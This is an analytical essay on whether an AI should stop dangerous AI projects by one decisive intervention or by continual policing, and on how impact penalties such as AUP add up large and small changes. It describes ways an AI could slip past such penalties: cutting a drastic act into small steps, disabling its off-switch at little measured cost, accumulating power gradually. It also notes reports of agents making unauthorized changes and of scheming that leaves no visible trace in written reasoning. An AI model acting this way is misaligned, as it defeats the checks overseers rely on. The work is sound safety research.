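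Another commenter defended the term "pivotal act" by replying that such rules of thumb are extremely general. They may hold for most complex systems and still fail in an exceptional case, and people can't tell from the rule itself when a case is exceptional. AGI would be unprecedented, so the rarity of past pivotal acts is weak evidence about whether people need one now. The commenter also thought concrete plans look harder than vague ones mainly because their difficulties are easier to see.

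The critic objected that although heroism sometimes works, most of the safety comes from elsewhere. For example, developers might find that better-aligned systems also perform better, which would give them a commercial incentive to make their systems safer. Enough pressures of this kind could make the world safer without any single event that people would recognize as important at the time.

Neither of them had much evidence about AI. The power plant is a fair analogy if early failures are small enough to learn from, but engineers also know what a working plant looks like and can shut one down while they fix it. A third participant pointed out that many plans sound somewhat helpful, but the danger continues unless together they end the period in which anyone's AGI could destroy the world, and some sets of helpful plans will not do that however many people combine. The critic mostly did not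 share the assumption that small changes generally fail to add up.

### Standing restraint between rivals

Some recent proposals are closer to Critch's process than to a single act, though he might not endorse them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. If one state's AI project threatened to give it overwhelming power, other states could sabotage the project. Knowing this, no state would push ahead. The paper compares MAIM to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War and denies advocating attacks. MAIM relies on things that states can already do, such as cyberattacks. The paper contrasts it with a pivotal act in which someone, possibly not even a government, melts all the GPUs.

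Under MAIM, states would have to keep watching one another's projects indefinitely and be ready to sabotage again each time somebody ignored the threat. These interventions would not necessarily be small. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes them as ranging from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical attacks. It also warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. A policing strategy can therefore become a choice between doing nothing and doing something enormous, because the milder tools stop working.

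In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the heads of OpenAI, proposed another kind of restraint in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want laboratories to agree on the limits and to require safeguards before each step up. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text.

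Under this plan people would decide at every threshold whether to go on, but the thresholds can move. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying that the limits can rise as people become more capable and more confident in safety measures. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the statement, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is too harsh if someone independent can refuse to raise a limit, but about right if the companies that want to go further judge for themselves whether the safeguards are good enough.

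On the same day, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore reports that Anthropic had postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve later ones. The 14-day wait is the kind of small step that Critch's argument relies on, because one company can take it without threatening anyone and others can copy it.

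### Harm that people notice in time

The basic safety argument is the same for the guardian and the distributed process. A mistaken small step does limited harm, and people can see the result of each step before the next one, then correct course or stop. Wrongly blocking a shipment of chips costs somebody money, which an apology and a second shipment will mostly repair, but no comparable repair is possible if an AI melts every GPU in the world for a reason that turns out to be wrong.

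*Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz's early 2025 proposal for "Bounded AI", states what this argument assumes. It borrows a description of alignment as the problem of dealing with impact that has unknown size and cannot be interrupted. If people cannot solve that problem, they might avoid it by building only systems whose impact is limited and can be interrupted. Such a system could have large effects, but only within a chosen domain and subject to certain constraints.

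One example is a laboratory assistant that looks for new drugs. It needs to understand the scientific literature and design experiments, but it should not be good at persuading people or at the kind of computer engineering that would let it copy itself elsewhere. A trustworthy person or a simple automated system checks each experiment for safety before the assistant carries it out. Mateusz hopes there is a "Goldilocks Zone" of abilities, enough to deliver most of what people want from superintelligence but not enough to cause a catastrophe.

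Interruption is a second layer of protection for cases where people are unsure how capable the system is. It depends on harmful effects becoming noticeable before they become unacceptable, and on people who notice them still being able to prevent the worst of them. That is plausible for a drug laboratory, where a bad compound must pass animal and then human trials before it reaches the public.

Bounded AI is the closest of these proposals to an impact penalty, but a bound only rules out impacts above a certain size, while a penalty gives an AI a reason to choose the smaller of any two impacts. A bounded AI might therefore make a thousand changes, each just within the limit, without losing anything unless its designers had also limited the total impact.

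The proposal is also a rather poor fit for continual policing. Mateusz calls a domain high-risk when the abilities needed to do great good there are hard to separate from those sufficient to do unacceptable damage. An AI that can find and disable any dangerous project in the world can presumably do the same to most other things. Mateusz also excludes dangerous domains that people understand too poorly to set the bounds, such as automated alignment research taken as a whole. One reader thought that the proper aim for a bounded AI was to carry out a pivotal act, and asked how the idea differed from corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. Mateusz replied that Bounded AI concerned systems not powerful enough to need to be fully corrigible. An AI able to police the world's laboratories would presumably be too powerful to count as one of these systems.

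The proposal has open problems even in tamer domains. Nobody knows whether the Goldilocks Zone exists, or whether a system in it would stay there. Mateusz was somewhat encouraged by the uneven abilities of the models of the time, one of which could answer doctoral-level questions but could not play perfect tic-tac-toe. He was also encouraged that chatbots had so far had little effect on the economy and, as another writer had put it, had not yet done anything important. That last point no longer holds, since by late 2026, as Landymore notes, mathematicians were dealing with an AI-written solution to the Riemann hypothesis. Mateusz had allowed for such progress and suggested that developers might deliberately shape a model's abilities once the gaps no longer arose on their own, but how to do that remains an open question. A capable system might also scheme without leaving a visible trace in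 its written reasoning, and then the harm would not be noticeable in time.

### When one lapse is fatal

A guardian can make a mistake by intervening when it should not or by missing a threat. Small steps protect well against the first mistake, since each unnecessary intervention is limited and people can complain about it. They protect much less against the second, because if the guardian overlooks the one laboratory that builds a catastrophic AI, it may have no later chance to correct the error.

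None of these writers does the arithmetic, but it is simple. Suppose that in each year of the watch there is a probability q of a fatal lapse, independent of other years. The chance of getting through n years is then

(1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 1 percent, the chance of surviving the Nanny's 200 years is about 13 percent. If q is 0.1 percent, it is about 82 percent. The chance of surviving a twenty-year watch is also 82 percent, even when q is 1 percent. So a long watch must be extremely reliable, and promising to stop after two centuries does little to reduce the reliability needed.

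A single act also accumulates risk if people have to repeat it. If it takes four acts to cover forty years of alignment research, and each has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster, the chance that all four avoid disaster is about 66 percent. Continual policing would be equally safe over the same forty years if its yearly risk were slightly more than 1 percent. Which course is safer depends on these numbers, which nobody has, and on how long the danger lasts.

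The case for small steps improves if the guardian learns. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 1 percent and halves every ten years as people fix the weaknesses they find. The chance of surviving 200 years is then about 82 percent, compared with 13 percent if the risk stays at 1 percent. But people can only learn from lapses they survive, such as an illegal project that an inspector discovers late but still in time. And the risk could just as well grow, if better algorithms let smaller and smaller groups build dangerous systems.

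Building a dangerous AI also takes time, so continual monitoring usually has more than one chance to catch a project. If a secret project takes a year and each monthly inspection has an even chance of finding it, the chance that all twelve miss it is 1 in 4,096. The layers of protection in a nuclear plant work on the same principle, but a single act has no such backup if it fails. However, the calculation assumes that the inspections fail independently. A project that can hide from the first inspection will probably hide from the other eleven in the same way.

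## The case that an impact penalty should not make this choice

A third position is that designers should not leave this choice to an impact penalty. A penalty strict enough for safety could prevent a pivotal act, and it may prevent continual policing as well. People would then have to choose between the two on other grounds. Nobody seems to have argued this about these two courses in particular, but it follows from doubts that researchers have raised about impact penalties in general. Alexander Turner, who developed AUP, came to share some of those doubts.

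### Turning down the dial

Armstrong and Levinstein imagine designers starting with a very high μ and lowering it. They warn that the AI could suddenly go from useless to dangerous, because the safe range between the two could be very narrow.

A small calculation, which is not in their paper, shows that the jump can happen however finely people turn the dial. Suppose the AI has three options:

- Doing nothing has u = 0 and R = 0.
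- Watching the most advanced laboratory has u = 0.3 and R = 40.
- Disabling every chip factory has u = 0.95 and R = 100.

The AI prefers disabling the factories to doing nothing when μ is below 0.0095, and throughout that range disabling them also scores higher than watching. The AI prefers watching to doing nothing only when μ is below 0.0075, so no value of μ makes it choose watching. If watching had an R of only 20, the AI would choose it for any μ between about 0.008 and 0.015.

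In this example, no setting will make the AI choose the modest plan unless that plan achieves more per unit of impact than the drastic one. This condition is hard to meet in a prevention task, where half-measures may achieve very little. For example, stopping three of four rival projects still leaves one that could destroy the world.

Armstrong and Levinstein consider it a more fundamental problem that news of any action by the AI may affect AI development, economic policy and even philosophy. The AI may be able to predict some of these effects, so every visible action could have a large impact, and μ would have no safe range. Disabling the world's chip factories would certainly make the news, and a campaign of sabotage against laboratories would too before long.

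They do suggest a way to get a large result from low-impact AIs. In their asteroid example, people ask one AI for the x-coordinate at which to aim a laser and another for the y-coordinate. Each AI cares only about worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses regardless of the AI's answer, so a correct answer has little impact. Both AIs answer correctly, and the laser hits the asteroid. The method fails if the AIs can detect each other. It might therefore work for a decisive intervention that people could reduce to a few numbers, but it is unlikely to work for policing, because a guard has to observe the world.

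### Objective, safe and useful

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, wrote in March 2019 that it is hard for an impact measure to be objective, safe and useful at once. He called a measure objective if it does not depend on human values, safe if it prevents every catastrophe, and useful if the AI can still do worthwhile things. For example, a measure could give every action except doing nothing a penalty greater than any possible reward. That measure would be objective and safe but not useful, because the AI would never do anything.

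Shah gave the example of an AI designing a robot to care for elderly people, which might also help someone build a dangerous AGI. He suspected that AUP would either block the design or, if loose enough to allow it, also allow a catastrophic plan for some other goal. He also doubted that an AI under AUP could save people from an asteroid or hostile aliens, even if it knew they wanted it to. The same doubt applies to stopping a catastrophic AI, whether through one decisive intervention or many small ones. Shah had no proof, but he wanted anyone proposing a new impact measure to explain why his argument did not apply to it.

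Daniel Filan, another researcher, had a similar doubt. He pointed out that any computer that does something important gives off heat, which moves air molecules and eventually changes the weather. People also wait for its programs to finish, so they meet different people and have different children. An impact measure has to ignore nearly all of this and still count what matters, so it needs a description of the world much like the one people use to judge outcomes. Filan suspected that this would take about as much human input as teaching an AI values, in which case designers could teach it values and do without the penalty. He called this an impression more than a belief.

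Someone else in the same discussion thought a measure could borrow from human values as long as it was easier to build than a full account of them. Shah and others had already developed a method that infers what people care about from the state of the world before the AI acts. If a room is full of unbroken vases, people have presumably taken care not to break them. This could backfire in a prevention task. People have also put great effort into building chip factories and AI laboratories, so the same reasoning would count against interfering with them.

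Wei Dai, a writer on AI safety, thought AUP was an attempt to get around the difficulty by aiming only to avoid catastrophic side effects. But an AI safe only in this sense would be unfit for ordinary work, such as inventing a better widget, because it might still do serious damage. People would have to reserve it for reducing existential risk, where lesser damage could be worth accepting. If Dai and Shah are both right, the penalty would prevent most of the work that justifies using such an AI. There may be exceptions, such as checking another system's safety proof, but disabling all rivals at once doesn't seem to be one, and neither does policing them for years.

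Paul Christiano asked whether the outcomes people fear involve more impact than the ones they want. He expects AI to make the world change faster and faster until people can no longer steer it. They will want AI to help them negotiate and enforce agreements, and it is unclear what "low impact" means for an AI with that job. He thought low impact was better suited to a time when everyone has decided not to transform the world with AI and mainly worries about doing so by accident. That sounds more like the period after people have contained the danger than the period when they are still trying to contain it.

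### Turner's replies

Turner warned Shah against making claims about every possible impact measure. He thought people had struggled with the problem partly because they believed such claims. After two months of work by one person, AUP seemed to have overcome several difficulties that had looked impossible, though he did not claim it was ready for AGI. He also argued that AUP rules out certain methods rather than goals, and that nobody had yet named a goal an AUP agent could not pursue in some low-impact way.

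He expected AUP to give an AI some indirect sense of what people want. If people will switch the AI off when they see it misbehave, then misbehaving changes what it will be able to do later, which incurs a penalty. Shah welcomed this, but replied that AUP became less objective the more it relied on people's approval. Relying on approval also did not address the asteroid example.

Turner proposed measuring impact in units of some tiny action, such as making one paperclip. Designers would start with a small allowance, raise it slowly and stop as soon as the AI became useful. The units make the allowance easier to interpret, but designers still cannot know which new plans the next increase will allow until they try it. Turner accepted a colleague's warning that the scheme tempts greedy people to keep raising the allowance.

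Turner later wrote that he was "not that excited" about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. By then he valued the research mainly for making people less confused about power and impact. He argued that competition would tempt developers to cut corners. If people used low-impact AIs to reach a stable future without knowing how to align AI, the first person to loosen the penalty too far, or drop it, would cause an irreversible catastrophe. This is a particular problem for continual policing, since every additional year gives someone another chance to do so.

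Turner has since added a notice to some of these posts on his website. The posts treat a reward function as specifying an AI's goal, which he now calls a misconception. He writes that reward shapes the AI's circuits, and that in many cases it acts more like a setting for how strongly the AI learns from each experience.

If he is right, an AI trained with an impact penalty will not necessarily want to have a low impact. If designers use the penalty only in training, the AI's choice depends on the habits it learned there. It might have learned to be careful around vases but learned nothing about chip factories. The formula U = u − μR would then not predict whether it would prefer a decisive intervention or years of policing. The formula still applies to a system that calculates the penalty each time it acts.

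### A test in the Game of Life

Experiments can at least show whether an agent with an impact penalty is still useful. The first tests of AUP used tiny grid worlds with dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), by Wainwright and Eckersley, introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. The paper said AUP needed further research before anyone could apply it to large, changing environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, then applied AUP to SafeLife.

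Their agent moved around a large grid and could create or destroy cells next to it. It earned rewards for creating gray cells in marked places or, in one task, for removing red cells. The grid also contained green patterns, which did not affect the agent's reward. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from the arrangement they would have reached without the agent.

AUP's penalty did not refer to the green cells either. It measured changes in the agent's ability to pursue a single arbitrary goal, which a program generated from what the agent saw while moving at random. The researchers compared AUP with PPO and DQN, two standard learning algorithms that had no penalty. They also tested a version of AUP with a cruder random goal and, separately, a naive penalty on any change from the starting state. Most agents trained for five million steps.

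| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward, compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Create gray cells | 28% | Higher |
| Create gray cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create gray cells while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

In a separate series of runs on the first task, AUP earned 98 percent of PPO's reward with just over half the side effects. The naive penalty prevented more damage than AUP in two of the tasks but earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with the naive penalty wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

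The penalty's weight did have a useful range in this game. It normally rose to 0.1 during training. When it rose to 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher weights the agent stopped moving entirely. But Turner and colleagues raised the weight from 0.001, so the agent could learn its task before the penalty became severe, whereas Armstrong and Levinstein describe lowering it. Starting with almost no penalty is safe in a game, where the agent can break things while it learns, but an AI could not safely practice that way on the world's laboratories.

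In all four tasks, an agent could do the job without causing the damage. None of the tasks required the agent to prevent something that would otherwise have happened, which is the kind of task where the skeptics expect a penalty to fail.

### Side effects in language-model agents

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) still described impact measures as limited to relatively simple environments such as grid worlds, because they require information about the environment's state that an agent in an open-ended setting does not have. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by testing for them at evaluation time.

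One such test, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), gave eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. These models have since had successors. The agent made a change the user had not authorized in 15.2 percent of all runs, and in 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. In one task, the user asked for a reply to a customer's complaint, and four of the models also added a comment to a related internal ticket.

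The researchers then told three of the models to stop and ask before contacting outsiders or changing anything the user had not named. This cut the rate of unauthorized changes by 52 to 71 percent, but task success fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. GPT-5.4's rate of unauthorized changes fell from 18.3 to 5.2 percent and its success rate from 95.7 to 79.1 percent. Telling the models to list their intended changes first lowered task success less, but it clearly reduced unauthorized changes in only one model.

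This test counts a change as a side effect if nobody authorized it, whatever its size. A stray comment on a ticket would count, even though an impact penalty might barely register it. Disabling every chip factory would not count if people had authorized the AI to do it. A permission rule therefore leaves people to choose between a decisive intervention and continual policing. Deciding what to permit takes human judgment even in an office. When three volunteers reviewed 106 possible changes, they reached no clear majority on 28 of them.

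Training against particular bad actions seems to interfere less with the task. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, rewarded a small language model for completing command-line tasks and penalized it whenever a fixed set of rules detected a destructive command. The penalized model averaged 0.7 violations per attempt, compared with 3.7 for a model rewarded only for success. Both models rarely succeeded, at rates of about 10 and 12 percent, a difference within the noise. The penalized model also issued about three times as many productive commands, so it was not avoiding violations merely by being passive. But when Li and Shi used a penalty without any reward for the task, success fell to zero in every run, which they call the "inaction trap".

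These results are consistent with Shah's claim, because making the penalty useful meant giving up objectivity. People had decided in advance which commands were bad. Li and Shi also advise penalizing only bad actions, never a lack of progress, because an agent penalized for unproductive steps can avoid the penalty by doing nothing. A guard's worst failure would be missing a dangerous project, so under this advice the reward for its task would have to give it a reason to keep looking.

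The closest recent relative of AUP appears in the work of Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Several weaker models score each action an agent might take, and the penalty measures how far those scores differ from their scores for a cautious default action. The system calculates this penalty whenever the agent acts, so Turner's point about training does not apply to it. It also adjusts its own dial. If λ is the penalty's weight, the rule is

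λ (next step) = λ + η(loss − α)

The loss is the harm observed after the latest action, α is the average rate of harm people will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. The weight rises after a harmful action and gradually falls after safe ones.

Overman and Bayati tried this on text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels unethical choices. In one game, the agent without a penalty had a violation rate of 21.5 percent and an average reward of 54.0. With a target of 15 percent, the violation rate fell to 12.7 percent and the reward stayed about the same, at 55.5. With a target of 5 percent, the violation rate fell to 6.2 percent, but the reward dropped to 39.5.

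A self-correcting dial partly answers Armstrong and Levinstein's objection, as long as people can survive the mistakes it learns from. It might suit the routine parts of policing, where a wrongly blocked shipment would make the AI more cautious next time. It would not help with a decisive intervention, because there is no later step where the lesson could be applied. Overman and Bayati warn that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Their guarantee also assumes that the default action is always harmless, which is false in a prevention task if the default is to do nothing.

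## How a penalty adds up one large change and many small ones

Armstrong and Levinstein's R is a single number, but most later penalties calculate a number for each step the AI takes and combine them into a total. How they do so can decide whether one large change is penalized less than many small ones, even if everyone agrees on the size of each step.

None of the published work seems to compare the two courses numerically, so this example is invented and its numbers are arbitrary. A decisive intervention changes the world by 60 units in one period, after which the AI stops. Continual policing changes it by 1 unit in each of 100 periods. A period could be a month, and a unit is whatever the deviation measure counts. Both courses are equally likely to succeed, so the AI chooses the one with the lower penalty.

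These sizes exclude the catastrophe that either course prevents, although some baselines would count it. Each action's size is also assumed to include everything the action causes, such as the later work of any machines it launches.

### From single changes to a total

| How the penalty combines the changes | Decisive intervention | Continual policing | Lower penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the sizes | 60 | 100 | Decisive intervention |
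| Adds the squares of the sizes | 3,600 | 100 | Policing |
| Adds the square roots of the sizes | About 7.7 | 100 | Decisive intervention |
| Counts the actions, whatever their size | 1 | 100 | Decisive intervention |
| Counts only the largest single change | 60 | 1 | Policing |
| Forbids any action larger than 5 | Forbidden | Allowed | Policing |
| Adds the sizes over an endless watch, discounting by a factor of 0.95 per period | 60 | 20 | Policing |
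| The same, with a factor of 0.99 | 60 | 100 | Decisive intervention |
| Charges in every period for the distance from a world without the AI, if the effects of policing fade at once | 6,000 | 100 | Policing |
| The same, if the effects of policing accumulate | 6,000 | 5,050 | Policing |

With a plain sum, the result depends on how long the danger lasts. The two courses incur the same total penalty if the watch lasts 60 periods, and policing incurs a lower penalty if the watch is shorter. Operators may not know how long the danger will last when they switch the AI on.

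Squaring the sizes makes sense if damage grows faster than the change that causes it. An economy might easily cope with losing one chip shipment a month, but not with losing sixty at once. Policing gets the lower penalty even if the sizes are raised to a power well below 2. Its penalty is 100 whatever the power, because 1 raised to any power is 1, and the decisive intervention's penalty is higher than 100 once the power is above about 1.12.

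Square roots suit the opposite case, in which the first small change causes most of the disruption. If the news that an AI has interfered with a laboratory is enough to upset governments and markets, how much the AI did there may matter less, and policing causes the upset again with each intervention.

Control engineers face a similar choice when they decide how hard a machine should push at each moment. *Maximum Hands-Off Control* (2014) proves that one can find the control signal that stays at exactly zero for as long as possible by minimizing the plain sum of the effort. The machine then pushes with either full force or none, a pattern known as "bang-off-bang". Engineers who want to keep an engine from overheating minimize the sum of the squared effort instead, which spreads the work out. They can also combine the two sums to get something in between. This is only an analogy, since effort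 is not the same as impact, but it shows the same tendency for a plain sum to allow bursts with long rests between them and for squares to favor steady, gentle action.

Krakovna and colleagues tested a measure that behaves much like a count of actions regardless of their size. It measures how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Any irreversible action makes that impossible and gets the maximum penalty of 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. In one test, an agent had to push a box out of its way. It could take a short path that left the box stuck in a corner for good, or a slightly longer path that left the box movable. Both paths ruled out an exact return to the baseline, so both got the full penalty, and the agent took the short one with every baseline tested. Two other measures, one of them AUP's, gave the stuck box a higher penalty and led the agent to take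 the longer path.

If a penalty has a maximum like this, the penalty for one enormous irreversible act is no larger than the penalty for the smallest irreversible act of policing, and the AI incurs the policing penalty many times.

### Cutting a large act into pieces

The AI may also be able to split the decisive intervention into small steps. Suppose it disables the same factories in sixty steps of size 1. A penalty on squared sizes falls from 3,600 to 60, even less than the penalty for policing. A penalty on the largest single change falls from 60 to 1. A limit of 5 per action no longer stops the AI, which could stay within it using only twelve steps of size 5. A penalty on the square roots of sizes rises from 7.7 to 60, so the AI has a reason to do as much as possible in each action.

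Only the plain sum comes to 60 either way. The totals under the other rules depend partly on granularity, meaning how finely the designers or the AI divide behavior into actions. A penalty that seems to favor policing may therefore actually favor carrying out the decisive intervention in small pieces, which changes the world just as much.

Something similar already happens with ordinary software agents. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a fleet of purchasing agents that all responded to the same price alert. Each purchase stayed within its own limit, but together they far exceeded the loss their owner was willing to risk. When the system checked a shared running total before each purchase, the fleet stayed within the owner's limit, as long as the system priced the purchases correctly. Splitting a large order into many small ones evaded the individual limits but not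 the running total.

*CASEL* (2026), a design for agents that use software tools, can limit both the harm from each action and the total. An action goes ahead directly only if its estimated harm is below a threshold, and an optional ledger blocks it if the running total would exceed a budget. With the ledger, the expected harm from all these actions stays within the budget as long as no estimate is lower than the action's true expected harm. Estimates that are right on average do not guarantee this. Monitoring the world's laboratories would require thousands of such estimates, while a decisive intervention might require only one, though people would have much less experience to base it on.

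### Discounting

Many AI systems give less weight to rewards and penalties the further off they are. With a discount factor γ, a penalty of 1 counts as 1 now, γ in the next period, γ² in the one after, and so on. A watch that never ends then has a finite total penalty of

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

The total penalty for an endless watch is 20 at a discount factor γ of 0.95 and 100 at 0.99. The penalty for the decisive intervention is 60 in both cases because it happens in the first period. The two penalties are equal when γ is about 0.983. Turner and colleagues used a default of 0.996 in their 2019 tests of AUP, which would give an endless watch a penalty of 250.

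The discount factor, a small technical setting, can therefore reverse the AI's choice. Designers usually pick it so that learning works well, and probably nobody would think of it as deciding whether an AI should keep watch forever. Discounting also gives the AI a reason to delay. At a factor of 0.95, waiting twenty periods cuts the discounted penalty for the decisive intervention from 60 to about 21.5, if the AI can wait that long despite the danger.

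### Paying again for a change that lasts

With a fixed inaction baseline, a lasting change adds to the AI's penalty in every period until it wears off, like the front door that the household robot left open. If the decisive intervention permanently moves the world 60 units from where it would have been, the penalty is 60 in each of the 100 periods, or 6,000 in total. The total penalty for policing is only 100 if each effect disappears by the next period. If the effects are instead permanent and accumulate, the distance grows from 1 to 100, and the total is 1 + 2 + … + 100, or 5,050.

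Policing would probably fall between these extremes. If each intervention sets a rival back for ten periods, for example, the total is 955. If the effects are permanent, policing incurs the larger penalty once it lasts longer than 119 periods. By then it has changed the world about twice as much as the single act did.

A penalty like this discourages decisive interventions because it is largest for the ones that work best. Disabling factories for one period adds a penalty of 60, and disabling them for good adds a hundred times as much. The AI therefore has a reason to choose a method that wears off, or to undo its work later, like the robot that rescued a vase and then disposed of it. When Krakovna and colleagues tested a similar case with the fixed baseline, every agent whose penalty counted gains as well as losses undid its work.

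With the stepwise inaction baseline, the penalty counts each change only once, when the AI makes it. Turner and colleagues introduced the baseline partly for this reason. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), which describes agents that imagine the consequences of an action before taking it, adopts the baseline for the same reason. In the example, the totals return to 60 and 100. So if the effects of policing fade at once, changing the baseline alone turns a penalty that strongly favors policing into one that favors the decisive intervention.

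Penalizing an action only once creates a problem when its effects are delayed, because that single penalty has to cover everything that will follow. In an example from Turner and colleagues, people will shut an agent down unless it disables its off-switch within the first two time steps, and the penalty measures changes in the agent's ability to stay on. If the agent disables the switch at once, that ability has a value of 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their usual discount factor. If it does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch at the next, so the value is 249. The measured impact of disabling the switch is therefore only 1, although the actual difference between staying on and being shut down is 250.

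The same thing could happen with a decisive intervention, though Turner and colleagues do not apply their example to one. Suppose the AI could disable the factories either this month or next month. Comparing disabling them now with a single month of inaction would show hardly any change in what the AI is able to do, so even a very large intervention would be measured as a slight change in timing.

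The remedy is to compare longer stretches of the future. In most of their tests, Turner and colleagues had the agent compare the predicted result of taking the action and then doing nothing until the ninth time step with that of doing nothing from the start. Krakovna and colleagues instead take a weighted average over the whole future that gives the first period a weight of 1 − γ and each later period a little less than the one before.

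With this average, the penalty again depends on how long each change lasts. At a discount factor of 0.99, a permanent change of 60 still counts as 60, but a change of 1 that lasts only one period counts as 0.01. A hundred periods of policing would add up to a penalty of 1 if each effect lasted only one period, and 100 if the effects were permanent. With this version of the stepwise baseline, the AI would prefer policing to the decisive intervention if the effects of policing wore off quickly, and the decisive intervention if they didn't.

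### How AUP adds up a plan

AUP, the penalty on changes in what an AI is able to achieve, is a sum over steps. In the first version, which Turner published in 2018, the AI gives a plan with n steps the score

u − (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ) / (N × I)

The penalty for step k is

Pₖ = Σ wⱼ |Qⱼ(k) − Qⱼ(k − 1)|

Here u is the plan's score on the assigned task, between 0 and 1. Qⱼ(k) is how well the AI could pursue some other goal j if it carried out the first k steps of the plan and then did nothing until the plan ended. The vertical bars mean gains and losses both count. The AI adds up these changes over all the other goals, and the weights wⱼ give more importance to goals with simpler descriptions. I is the unit of impact, the penalty for making one paperclip, and N is the number of units the designers allow.

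Suppose the plan is to open a door, walk across a room and sit down. To find the penalty for walking, the AI compares two futures. In one it opens the door, walks across the room and waits. In the other it opens the door and waits. The penalty is the difference in what it could achieve afterwards. The AI does the same for opening the door and for sitting down, then adds the three penalties.

The AI makes the comparison only at the end of the plan, so the formula can miss a change that has faded by then. If the AI makes itself more intelligent for an hour, for example, the change might not show up. Turner suggests also measuring each step's effect immediately and using the larger of the two results. This matters a good deal for policing, because an AI could break into a laboratory's network, spoil a training run and withdraw with its abilities much as they were. Only the immediate comparison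 would register the power it had while it was inside.

### Why finer steps never cost less

An AI might hope to reduce its AUP penalty by dividing a plan into smaller actions. Turner shows that it can't, using the triangle inequality, which states that going from one place to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. For an ability that starts at a, moves to b and ends at c,

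|c − a| ≤ |b − a| + |c − b|

Suppose a plan raises the AI's ability to pursue some goal from 0.5 to 0.8. If the AI does this in one step, the penalty is 0.3. If it takes two steps and its ability is 0.65 after the first, the penalties are 0.15 and 0.15, which also add up to 0.3. If its ability first rises to 0.9 and then falls to 0.8, the penalties are 0.4 and 0.1, and the total is 0.5.

Dividing an action into smaller steps therefore raises the total penalty only when one step partly reverses another. This happens if the AI's ability to pursue even one of the goals in the sum rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. The paperclip still counts as a single action however finely the designers divide the others, so the unit of measurement does not shrink with the steps.

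The argument compares ways of dividing the same behavior. It does not prove that a hundred small interventions would incur a larger penalty than one large one, because those are different behaviors with different results. But it suggests which kinds of policing would be heavily penalized. Suppose an AI takes over a laboratory's computers each month to inspect them, which raises its ability to pursue some goal by 0.5, and then hands them back. The two steps add 1 to the penalty, so a hundred months add 100. Comparing only the start and end of that period would show no change.

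A decisive intervention may consist of thousands of separate commands, but if they all push the AI's abilities in the same direction, their total penalty is no larger than that of one command with the same result. AUP's sum therefore tends to favor a decisive intervention over policing that repeatedly takes powers and gives them up. AUP doesn't penalize the AI when other people reverse its changes. If a rival replaces the chips the AI blocked, the replacement adds no penalty, but the AI is penalized again when it blocks the next order.

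Turner lists as an open question whether a penalty should depend on granularity. Designers could largely remove the dependence by comparing the whole plan with doing nothing and penalizing only the difference. But the AI might then evaluate the same plan differently once it was halfway through, and it could lower its total penalty by undoing what it had done. Adding up a penalty for each step prevents this reduction, since no step's penalty can be negative. However, it also penalizes the AI for reversing something with good reason, such as giving back powers it no longer needs.

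The 2019 version of AUP is less well protected against small steps. Turner and colleagues let designers divide each step's penalty by the AI's current total ability to pursue the other goals. Suppose, in an example that is not from their paper, that an AI increases all its abilities by 1 percent a hundred times in a row. Each step's penalty is 0.01, so the total is 1, and the AI's abilities end up about 2.7 times what they were. Gaining the same abilities in one jump would bring a penalty of 1.7. Losses are penalized more when they are gradual. Giving up 1 percent of its abilities a hundred times also brings a total penalty of 1, while losing the same amount at once brings about 0.63.

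With this scaling, an AI that gradually accumulates power receives a smaller total penalty than one that seizes it. This is a concern for continual policing, where power is likely to grow a little at a time. Turner and colleagues also allow designers to divide by the penalty of some mild action instead. In the 2018 version, the AI uses the smallest nonzero value it has ever calculated for the paperclip, so that the unit cannot grow as the AI becomes more powerful.

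Scaling by total ability can also deter an AI from finishing a task if it is supposed to act once and then stop. In most of the 2019 tests, reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced all the agent's abilities to zero. This alone incurred a penalty equal to λ, the penalty's weight. The reward for reaching the goal was 1, so an agent with a λ above 1 never finished its task. An AI can carry out a decisive intervention and then sit idle without further penalty, but the penalty for switching itself off permanently might exceed the task's reward. Operators who want the AI shut down afterwards would do better to switch it off themselves.

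### The impact budget

So far AUP's sum seems to favor the decisive intervention, but the design also pushes toward small ones. The AI can gain at most one point over doing nothing, as with Armstrong and Levinstein's score, so it never takes an action whose penalty is greater than N × I, even if the action is certain to succeed.

N × I is therefore the AI's impact budget, the most impact it can have before doing nothing becomes the better choice. In practice it will often use less, since few actions turn certain failure into certain success.

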